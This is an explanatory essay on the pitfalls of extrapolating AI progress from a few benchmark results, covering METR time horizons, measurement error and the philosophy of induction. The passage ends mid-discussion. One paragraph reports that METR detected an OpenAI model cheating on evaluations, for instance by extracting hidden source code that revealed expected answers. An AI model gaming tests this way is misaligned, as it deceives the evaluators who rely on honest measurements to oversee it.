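# Spurious regularities in forecasting AI progress from a few benchmark jumps or scaling results

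## What forecasters extrapolate and what makes a regularity spurious

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often extrapolate. They find a pattern in the test results of past models, usually a steady rate of growth, and assume that future models will follow it. Some of these patterns are spurious regularities, which hold in the observed cases but give no good reason to expect the same of the next ones. AI forecasters are particularly at risk of relying on them because they have few cases to work with and the tests change almost as often as the models. Such extrapolations can be influential. In November 2026, an estimate that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed helped push several well-known forecasters towards urgent alarm, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), although Anthropic had redacted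 the most important evidence.

A typical forecast extends a trend drawn from a few models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes, with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in between. From the first of these four models to the last, the task length doubled about every 3.7 months. A month of work (160 hours) is about five more doublings away, so extending the trend puts month-long tasks in mid-2027.

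Others have drawn the trend line differently. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, assumed a doubling every six or seven months and arrived at 2028. Writing for METR, one of the original METR paper's main authors defended the paper's date of 2030, which is based on almost the same pace but on models released up to early 2025.

### The measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Such a score must stay between 0 and 100%, so it cannot grow at a constant rate for long. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between strong models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often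 saturate within two years of release. Each benchmark therefore provides useful data for only a short period.

METR devised the time horizon to get around this. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, 50% unless another is given. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR obtains by timing people on tasks and fitting a curve that relates a model's success to task length. A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the model's running time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than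 to those of someone who already knows the project.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a statistical estimate of each model's overall capability, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ECI points have no natural unit, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. By that rule, a ten-point gain means tasks four times as long, so steady growth in ECI points already implies exponential growth in task length.

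A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its parameters, training data or computing power. Loss is the model's prediction error, so lower is better. A common form is L = E + a·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is computing power, E is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Because this formula doesn't include time, predicting a date with it also requires a forecast of how much computing power developers will buy, and that forecast can be wrong even if the law holds.

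### Logarithmic axes and doubling time

Charts of time horizons almost always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. A quantity that doubles in every equal period therefore climbs the same distance in every period, and its path is a straight line. In symbols, if the horizon is h₀ at date t₀ and the doubling time is D, then

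h(t) = h₀ · 2^((t − t₀)/D), and so log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + (t − t₀)/D.

The slope is 1/D, where D is the doubling time. To find when the line reaches a target H, the forecaster computes t₀ + D · log₂(H/h₀). For Claude Opus 4.5 and a target of one 160-hour work month, H/h₀ is 30 and its base-2 logarithm is 4.9. A doubling time of 3.7 months gives a wait of 18 months. METR's estimate for the whole series since 2019 is a doubling time of 196 days, which gives a wait of 32 months and moves the date to the middle of 2028.

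By this arithmetic, an error that grows with task length does more damage than one that changes every horizon by the same factor. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, correcting the error lowers the whole line by one doubling but leaves its slope the same, so the forecast moves by one doubling time, which is a few months. The METR author relies on this when he says it hardly matters whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. An error that grows with task length changes the slope. He passes on a colleague's warning that most of METR's longer tasks have no timed human attempts.

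A straight line on such a chart depends partly on the chosen measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so "improving exponentially" describes task length or test scores and may not describe capability itself.

### METR's series

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
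| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 5–66 h | March 2026, after a correction |
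| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 h | none given here | May 2026 |

The rows down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the table that METR (2026) published with Time Horizon 1.1, the second version of its task suite. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less. The Opus 4.6 figure includes the correction and the Opus 4.5 figure does not, so the step between them is, if anything, larger than the table shows. But the Opus 4.6 figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR counts only its private tasks. The Mythos entry is a lower bound, so it would be a mistake to fit it as a point estimate. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

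GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, has no row. In its evaluation summary, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and counts such runs.

METR updated the series on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks far longer than the old ones and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information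 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manages tasks of about a work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a changed set of tasks, so adding Astra to the bottom of the table and extending the line would combine results from two different task sets.

### How a regularity can be spurious

The simplest error is mistaking noise for progress. In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random variation, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. The later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively.

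Noise is harder to rule out when nobody can easily repeat the measurement. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, was twice that for GPT-5.2, the leader two months before, and lay above the earlier trend line. But the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like eight or twenty hours. Lee concluded that the acceleration many readers saw might be real or might be a statistical artefact. That seems right for this one point, and the Mythos result did not resolve the question because it was at the very edge of the task suite's range.

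A pattern can also come from how something is measured or which cases are chosen, and more data of the same sort will not remove it. For example, when METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not improved. METR considers the new suite better, and the new doubling time lies within the old one's error range, but a reader who compared the two doubling times would have seen faster progress when the difference came mostly from the change in tasks.

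The choice of cases matters as much. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The comparison period matters too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterward look fast.

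Finally, a pattern may be real but hold only over a limited range. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A line through those scores rises about 14 points a year and passes 100% in 2024, but GPT-4o scored 88.7% that year. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores cannot go much above 93%, and frontier models have since clustered just below that. The rise was real, but the two early scores could not be used to predict where it would stop. The later plateau is also poor evidence of a slowdown in AI, because it reflects the test's limit.

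A trend can hold only for one kind of work, as well as only for one period. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends across domains, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a wide spread even within one company's research. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

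### In-sample and out-of-sample

A line's in-sample fit is how closely it passes to the points used to draw it, and its out-of-sample fit is how closely it passes to points the forecaster did not use. Only out-of-sample fit resembles a forecast. A close in-sample fit is easy to get, because a line can always be drawn exactly through the results of two models, and a flexible enough curve will pass through the results of ten.

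To estimate horizons, METR must decide how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Giving each model its own steepness can only improve the fit to the existing data. But when METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the missing results, a single steepness shared by all models predicted best, because the separate values had mostly fit noise.

A successful out-of-sample prediction is good evidence that a regularity is not noise. It is weaker evidence that the regularity is not an artefact of measurement, since the next model is tested on the same tasks and its scores may be distorted in the same way. It does not show whether a real trend will end next year.

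### Dismissing a real trend

The opposite error is to dismiss a pattern that does continue. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, collects examples. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne held that computers could do only what a programmer could specify as a set of procedures, which deep learning soon disproved. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil also cites Robin Hanson, who in 2012 extrapolated from experts' views of past progress and put human-level AI a century or more away. It is too early to judge Hanson's forecast, but the other two were wrong because Frey, Osborne and Ng took what AI could do at the time as a guide to the kinds of task it would do later.

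Some sound objections to METR's chart do not bear on whether the trend will continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the Mythos figure by pointing out that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks are all software, and that nobody knows whether the curve will keep going. The low bar and the narrow tasks limit what the trend means for the wider economy. But the future of every trend is uncertain, and that uncertainty alone is no reason to expect this one to stop.

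Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the chart has almost no substance because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. If the testers were uniformly too slow, the line would shift but keep its slope, so the objection about testers works only if their bias grows with task length. The complaint about contrived tasks is harder to answer, and METR's November update gives it some support. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

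Failing to find a change is weak evidence against one when the data were unlikely to reveal it. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML V2, another benchmark it examined. But it had only about a year of scores from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it warns that such a short record gives little power to detect a break.

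## When past cases support a prediction

A forecaster who extends METR's trend line draws a conclusion about models nobody has built from models METR has tested. Philosophers call this kind of inference induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* defines one basic form, enumerative induction, as the inference from many observed Fs that are all G to the general law that all Fs are G. A weaker form concludes only that the next F will be G. Trend forecasters need only the weaker form, since they want to predict the next few models, not every model anyone will ever build.

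### Hume's problem

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no reasoning can justify induction without being circular. An argument for induction has to show that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot show this, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot show it either. The future has so far turned out much like the past, but concluding that it will continue to do so is itself an induction, which assumes what the argument has to prove.

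If a defender supports one rule of induction with a different one, the second rule needs a third to support it, and so on without end, as Norton (2003) points out in *A Material Theory of Induction*.

Hume thought that when people have often seen one kind of event follow another, they form a habit of expecting the second whenever they see the first. He did not conclude that they should stop making predictions. Critics have long complained that his account explains why people make predictions but not whether those predictions are justified.

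Hume's argument is of little use in a dispute about AI trends because it applies equally to every prediction, including one about tomorrow's tides. Anyone who objects to METR's curve needs to give a reason for trusting it less than tide forecasts.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that Hume had asked the right question but answered it too loosely. Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983) starts from how people justify deductions. They check a deduction against the rules of logic, and they accept those rules because the rules agree with the deductions they already find sound. When a rule conflicts with a particular inference, they revise one or the other. Goodman held that induction needs no other kind of justification, but that philosophers still have to explain what distinguishes valid predictions from invalid ones.

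Hume explained predictions as habits formed by past regularities. His account doesn't tell us when past cases support a prediction, because some regularities lead people to expect more of the same and others don't. Goodman gave an example in a lecture: every word his audience had heard from him so far had come before the lecture's last sentence. That regularity had no exceptions, but nobody would infer that all his future words would come before that sentence too.

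Nelson Goodman's best-known example uses an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue, because being grue depends only on its colour and whether anyone examines it before t.

Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Because t is still in the future, those emeralds are also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same number of supporting cases. But an emerald first examined after t should be green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its past instances support predictions about new ones. Green is projectible and grue is not, and he called the problem of explaining why the new riddle of induction.

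Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date and green's does not, since which definition mentions the date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let an object be bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of green mentions the date.

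The British philosopher Richard Swinburne offered a way to choose between "green" and "grue". We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue we must also know whether t has passed. This test separates the two words, but it would be too strict as a general rule for forecasting because some sensible predictions depend on dates. For example, if a company's lease on a data centre ends in January 2027, it is reasonable to forecast that the company will use the building until then and not afterwards.

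### One record, two forecasts

Time horizons can be made into a riddle of the same form. Take the rule that the horizon doubles every seven months, a round figure close to METR's estimate for the series since 2019. With t in months, the steady rule is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^((t − t₀)/7).

The plateau rule gives the same values up to a date T, here January 2027, and the constant value h(T) after that. The two rules predict the same horizon for any model tested before T, so they fit the record equally well.

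Bayes' theorem shows why more data of the same sort cannot help. Write E for all the results from before T. Then

P(steady | E) / P(plateau | E) = [P(steady) / P(plateau)] × [P(E | steady) / P(E | plateau)].

The last ratio is exactly 1, because both rules give the same probability to every result in E. Any preference between the rules therefore has to come from something other than their fit to these results. A forecaster's odds between them in December 2026 should be the same as her starting odds, however many models METR has tested by then.

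Even after T, it would take a while to tell which rule predicts better. By July 2027 the two predictions differ by a factor of 1.8. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended from a factor of 1.9 below the estimate to a factor of 2.3 above it, so a single result that imprecise could fit both rules. By January 2028 the predictions would differ by a factor of 3.3, enough for one equally precise result to clearly favor one rule.

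Whether the steady rule is simpler because it has no break depends on the measure used to state it, which is Goodman's point about vocabulary. Statisticians can penalise a curve for extra parameters such as a break date, but a curve with no break in one measure can have one in another. For example, we can define the adjusted horizon as the ordinary horizon up to January 2027 and, after that, as the ordinary horizon multiplied by 2^((t − T)/7). The table gives both measures under both rules, with the value in January 2027 set to 1.

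| Date | Horizon, steady rule | Horizon, plateau rule | Adjusted horizon, steady rule | Adjusted horizon, plateau rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| July 2026 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| January 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| July 2027 | 1.8 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| January 2028 | 3.3 | 1 | 10.8 | 3.3 |

In the adjusted measure, the plateau rule predicts smooth progress, with capability doubling every seven months throughout, and the steady rule predicts a sudden acceleration in 2027. Nobody would choose to measure AI this way, but the example is less far-fetched than it looks. Lewis complains that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a forecaster cannot simply assume that progress should be smooth when measured in minutes of human work.

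### Lawlike and accidental generalisations

Goodman connected projectibility with an older distinction between laws and accidental truths. The statement "all copper conducts electricity" is lawlike, and testing one piece gives some reason to expect the next piece to conduct. The statement "all the men in this room are third sons" may be just as true, but finding that one man is a third son gives no reason to expect that the man beside him is one too.

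Lawlike generalisations support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, and accidental generalisations do not. The law that copper conducts electricity implies that a piece of copper nobody ever wired up would have conducted a current if someone had wired it up. Suppose, by contrast, that all the coins in Goodman's pocket on a certain day were silver. This does not imply that a copper penny would have been silver if he had put it in his pocket, because the generalisation only summarises the coins that were there.

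Every model in the previous section's table of METR results comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which is an accidental generalisation of this sort. Adding a Google model would have broken it, so the pattern reflects which models the table includes and is not evidence about who can build a strong one.

The upward trend in the same table is harder to classify. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the line passes through about 160 minutes in June. A model released that June would probably have had a horizon of about that length if it came from a leading company after a training run of the usual size, but almost certainly not if a university group had trained it on a small budget. So the trend supports counterfactuals only while certain conditions hold, such as heavy spending on training, and a forecast from it depends on those conditions lasting.

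Counterfactuals can show that a regularity is accidental once somebody suspects it is, but they cannot solve the riddle, because people judge what would have happened using generalisations they already take to be lawlike. Someone who believed that emeralds were grue would also believe that an emerald left in the ground until after t would have been blue.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution depends on how entrenched a predicate is, meaning how much people have used it, or another word for the same things, in past projections. People have long used "green" this way, but never "grue". When two generalisations conflict, the one with much better entrenched predicates overrides the other.

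Goodman built this into a definition. A hypothesis is supported if it has some positive cases, unviolated if it has no negative ones, and unexhausted if some cases remain undecided. It is projectible when it meets all three conditions and every conflicting hypothesis that also meets them is overridden. If two conflicting hypotheses both meet the conditions and neither is overridden, neither is projectible. Goodman called the result presumptive because indirect evidence can later raise or lower a hypothesis's standing.

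If we ignore measurement error, both rules for the time horizon meet Goodman's conditions until January 2027. But people have projected steady doubling many times, for compound interest, bacteria and the number of transistors on a chip, while hardly anyone has projected "doubles until January 2027 and then stays flat". So on Goodman's account, the steady rule overrides the plateau rule.

Steady doubling does not beat every slowdown hypothesis so easily. Growth that starts fast and gradually levels off is also a familiar pattern, seen in epidemics and the spread of new products. An S-shaped curve that has not yet begun to bend would pass close to the same points as the steady rule, and its vocabulary is about as well entrenched. Both hypotheses are therefore non-projectible under Goodman's definition, so a forecaster cannot use the record alone to decide between continued doubling and a gradual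 levelling off.

Critics object that entrenchment is conservative because it favours the vocabulary people have already used, and scientific progress often consists of replacing that vocabulary. Goodman's partial answer was that a new predicate is ruled out only when it conflicts with a better entrenched one, and that it can inherit some entrenchment from related older predicates. "Time horizon" dates from 2025, but it could inherit some entrenchment from the long practice of measuring jobs by the hours they take.

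Also, entrenchment depends on how people have described the world, and it is not obvious why emeralds or AI models should conform to it. Goodman accepted that the line between valid and invalid predictions depends on those descriptions. But a prediction can use a familiar measure and still be wrong. The percentage of questions answered correctly is one of the most familiar measures in education, and a straight line through the early MMLU scores still gave a bad forecast.

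### Natural kinds

Another approach is to look at the things a term covers. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, linked Goodman's emeralds to an earlier puzzle about ravens by the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven tends to confirm that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, should confirm that all non-black things are non-ravens. That claim is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black", so it seems one could study ravens by looking at leaves. Quine answered that "raven" and "black" are projectible while "non-raven" and "non-black" need not be. Non-ravens include leaves, shoes and planets, and we learn little about the rest by studying one of them.

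This rests on the idea that some things belong together as a kind. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one and a blue one do, even if the green one and the blue one both count as grue. Quine thought that people are born with a rough sense of similarity. He also thought natural selection helps explain why it works as well as it does, since creatures that grouped things badly would have predicted worse and left fewer descendants. People also revise their groupings as they learn about a subject.

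A trend forecaster chooses a kind by choosing which models to include in the trend. If all large language models since GPT-2 form one kind, the forecaster should use METR's doubling time for the whole series. If reasoning models form a separate kind, the record starts much later and the doubling time is slightly more than half as long. The plateau rule treats models released after January 2027 as different in kind from earlier ones, so its supporters would have to name some difference besides the release date.

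Forecasters have to identify the kinds before they can use them to choose between predictions. Quine considered defining a kind as a set whose members are more alike than any outsider is to all of them. Goodman had already objected that definitions of this type would count a jumble of red round things, red wooden things and round wooden things as a kind. Norton adds that, in practice, scientists find their kinds in the central terms of their current theories. Chemistry has such a theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* reports that many take the chemical elements to be the paradigm. No theory of comparable authority sorts AI models into kinds, so forecasters who disagree about whether reasoning models are a new kind have little to appeal to except the trend they are arguing about.

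Norton also objects that even where the kinds are clear, knowing them isn't enough to judge how strong an induction is. Tigers are presumably as good a kind as bismuth, yet the weights of a few tigers are a poor guide to the weight of the next one.

### Inference to the best explanation

*Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* describes the main thesis of a 1965 paper by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman: warranted enumerative induction is a special case of inferring the best explanation of the evidence. On this view, counting instances does not itself justify an induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with elephants. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what she has seen. If she had seen the same number of elephants, but only at one zoo that collects grey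 ones, the conclusion would no longer follow because the zoo's policy would explain her observations just as well.

Harman's view naturally accounts for the emerald example. Traces of chromium or vanadium make an emerald green whether or not anyone has examined it. An explanation of why all emeralds are grue would need a cause that makes the unexamined ones blue, and nobody has any reason to believe that such a cause exists.

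Harman, as quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, requires that one be able to reject all the rival explanations before drawing a conclusion. A forecaster who wants to extend METR's trend therefore has to explain what produced it. The cause could be growing training runs or training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and changes in METR's task suite may account for some of the measured speed. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. If growing training runs produced the trend, it should slow when companies stop enlarging them. If training on checkable tasks produced it, the trend may continue in software for years without spreading to work that is harder to check.

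The plateau rule does badly on this test without a cause for a halt in 2027. The steady rule, "the horizon doubles every seven months," does not explain anything either. It only describes the results, so a forecaster who offers it as the reason for the next doubling is repeating the trend.

The usual objection is that the best available explanation may still be a poor one. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, pointed out that the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of, in which case we only pick the best of a bad lot. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the related possibility that scientists typically cannot eliminate every rival explanation and so lack the warrant Harman described. This seems true of AI forecasting, because companies keep many details of their training runs secret and outsiders often cannot rule out an explanation even when they have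 thought of it.

### Norton's licensing facts

John Norton, discussed above, thinks it is a mistake to search for a general rule of induction. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Chemists routinely make the first kind of inference after measuring only a few samples, but the second is unsafe however careful the measurements are.

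No general condition on the form of the inference seems to capture the difference. Requiring the samples to come from a uniform class doesn't help unless we cite particular facts about bismuth and wax. Without those facts, "uniform" means only "the sort of class for which this inference works". Norton thinks every universal rule of induction is likewise either too vague to be useful or reliant on facts that hold only in some subjects.

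On Norton's material theory, those facts justify the inference. Samples of a chemical element are generally alike in their physical properties, which justifies generalizing from a few pieces of bismuth to all of them. No such fact covers wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. A chemist who knows this can also judge how far to trust the inference and where to expect exceptions.

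The theory applies to failures as well as successes. Before modern chemistry, people had failed both to turn lead into gold and to make organic matter from inorganic matter, and the two records of failure looked alike. Chemistry later showed that chemical methods could not turn lead into gold, but that people had failed to make organic matter only because nobody had yet found the right method. The old view that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out resembles the case of organic matter. Computers had failed at many other tasks, but no fact about computers justified concluding that they could never do them.

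Norton argues that a forecaster has no good way to estimate the risk of an inference that rests on a general rule such as "trends continue". If she can state the fact on which the inference depends, the risk is that she is wrong about that fact, and she can look for evidence about it. In the limiting case, the fact and the evidence together entail the conclusion. For example, Isaac Newton proved that if the sun's pull weakened with distance as 1/rⁿ, a nearly circular orbit would slowly turn at a rate that depends on n. The orbits of the planets stay fixed, so n has to be 2, and the only remaining risk is that an assumption of the proof is wrong.

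AI has no theorem like Newton's, but a simple model shows what a licensing fact would do for the two forecasts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's time horizon h is proportional to Cᵏ, where C is the computing power used to train it, and that C grows by a factor g each year. The doubling time D in months then satisfies

12/D = k · log₂ g.

With k = 0.86 and computing power quadrupling every year, D is about 7 months. If computing power only doubles each year, D is about 14 months. If it stops growing in January 2027, the horizon stops growing too, and the plateau rule is correct. The date in that rule is then no longer arbitrary, because the halt in computing growth on that date causes the plateau. On Norton's account, a forecaster should choose between the two rules by finding out whether companies will keep enlarging their training runs and whether larger runs will keep helping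 as much as before.

Forecasts of an acceleration have to meet the same standard. "Doubles every seven months until 2027 and every month after that" fits the record as well as a steady seven-month doubling does. It deserves attention only if there is evidence for a cause, such as AI systems doing enough of the research by then to make it several times faster.

A natural objection is that Hume's problem returns. People also learn the licensing facts by induction, so each one needs a further fact to license it. Norton agrees that there is a regress but says it is neither certain to be infinite nor clearly harmful. Tracing a belief back to its evidence, and that evidence back to other evidence, is ordinary science. The chains may end in plain facts of experience that need no further support, but he concedes that nobody has shown how they end and that some could be circular.

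Norton later made a bolder claim. In *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* (2009), he holds that Hume's problem can no longer be set up once facts replace universal rules. On Skeels's reading in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, beliefs and uses of rules need justification, but facts are not the kind of thing that does, so the regress stops at facts. It is hard to see how this helps a forecaster. If companies will keep enlarging their training runs, that fact may make her inference good whether or not she knows it. But to decide how confident to be, she still needs evidence about what the companies will do.

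Other critics have looked for good inductions that do not seem to rest on any local fact. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton against one such case, credits Thomas Kelly with suggesting that this is the natural way to attack the theory. Someone who knows nothing about AI and sees seven points close to a straight line on an unlabelled chart seems to have at least some reason to expect the eighth point near that line. Norton could answer that she is drawing on wider experience of charts, most of which show quantities that change gradually. That may be right, but such general experience would support only a weak expectation, and she could not learn from it how far ahead to extend the line.

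For AI trends, the more pressing danger is circularity. Norton himself counts an induction as circular if the fact that licenses it is the same fact it is meant to establish. In the simple model above, the forecast depends on k staying constant. If a forecaster's only evidence for a constant k is that METR's line has been straight so far, she has gained nothing by introducing k. She needs evidence that does not come from the line, such as experiments that vary only the amount of training.

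Someone who finds no cause for a halt in January 2027 can reasonably set the plateau rule aside. But the doubling could still stop on many other dates, and their probabilities add up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it will go on indefinitely. Suppose that in each year from 2027 on, the trend has a 15% chance of ending if it has lasted until then. The chance that it ends before 2032 is then 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, even though no single year has more than a 15% chance of being its last.

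## Growth rates and accelerations read from a few models

A forecaster with good reason to expect METR's trend to continue still has to estimate how fast it is rising. Most published growth rates for AI come from fewer than twenty models, and some come from two. With so few models, an error in one score, a different starting date or a different rule for choosing models can change the rate a lot. A claim that progress has accelerated is even less certain, because it compares two such rates.

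### The rate between two models

The quickest way to estimate a doubling time is to take two models and divide the days between their release dates by the number of doublings between their time horizons. The table gives this estimate for successive models in METR's January 2026 results. Its last column allows for measurement error, using the calculation below the table.

| From | To | Days | Doublings | Doubling time | 95% range |
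|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 4.10 | 174 days | 130 to 263 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 50 days | 21 days to no growth |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 137 days | 51 days to no growth |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 188 days | 55 days to no growth |

If the estimates are accurate, progress became more than three times as fast in the spring of 2025 and was slightly slower than its old pace by the autumn. Measurement error alone could produce swings this large.

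To see why, write x for the base-2 logarithm of a model's horizon, so that one unit of x is one doubling. The rate between two models is

r = (x₂ − x₁)/Δt,

where Δt is the time between their releases. Suppose each x has an independent error with standard deviation s. The variances of the two errors add, so the difference x₂ − x₁ has a standard deviation of s√2, and the rate has a standard deviation of

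s√2/Δt.

Because Δt is in the denominator, the same errors do far more damage over two months than over two years.

METR puts its error bars at roughly a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction for most of the series. A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the standard deviation of each estimate, s, is about 0.5 doublings. The difference between two horizons then has a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are 1.01 doublings apart, or 1.4 standard deviations, and the 95% range for the difference runs from −0.4 to 2.4 doublings. The two results are therefore compatible with anything from no growth between February and April 2025 to a doubling every three weeks. METR's published intervals for these two models are a little narrower than a factor of two, but the range for the difference still just includes zero.

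In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o3 scores five ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two models' intervals do not overlap. This is good evidence that o3 was better, but the time horizons are too imprecise to show how fast the improvement was.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but they are partly shared. If a task is easier than its human completion time suggests, every model that solves it gets too long a horizon, so some of that error cancels when we compare two models. METR says that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate error bars imply. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference falls to s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s at 0.5, a correlation of about one half would be enough to distinguish the step to o3 from zero. METR gives no figure for the correlation, so it is hard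 to say whether the step can be distinguished from zero.

Errors are larger for the newest models. In its note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) quoted an earlier interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. These values differ by 0.9 doublings, slightly more than the measured gain from o3 to GPT-5.

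A forecaster can also use the formula to work out how long to wait. When s is 0.5, she needs two models about 13 months apart to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one.

### More models and longer records

A line through several models is better than a line through two, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect. When a forecaster fits a straight line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the line, the slope has a standard deviation of

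s/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ is the release date of model i and t̄ is the average date. With two models this reduces to s√2/Δt. Adding three more models, evenly spaced between the first and the last, cuts the error by only 11%, because models near the middle of the period carry little information about the slope. Keeping the same number of models and doubling the period cuts it by half.

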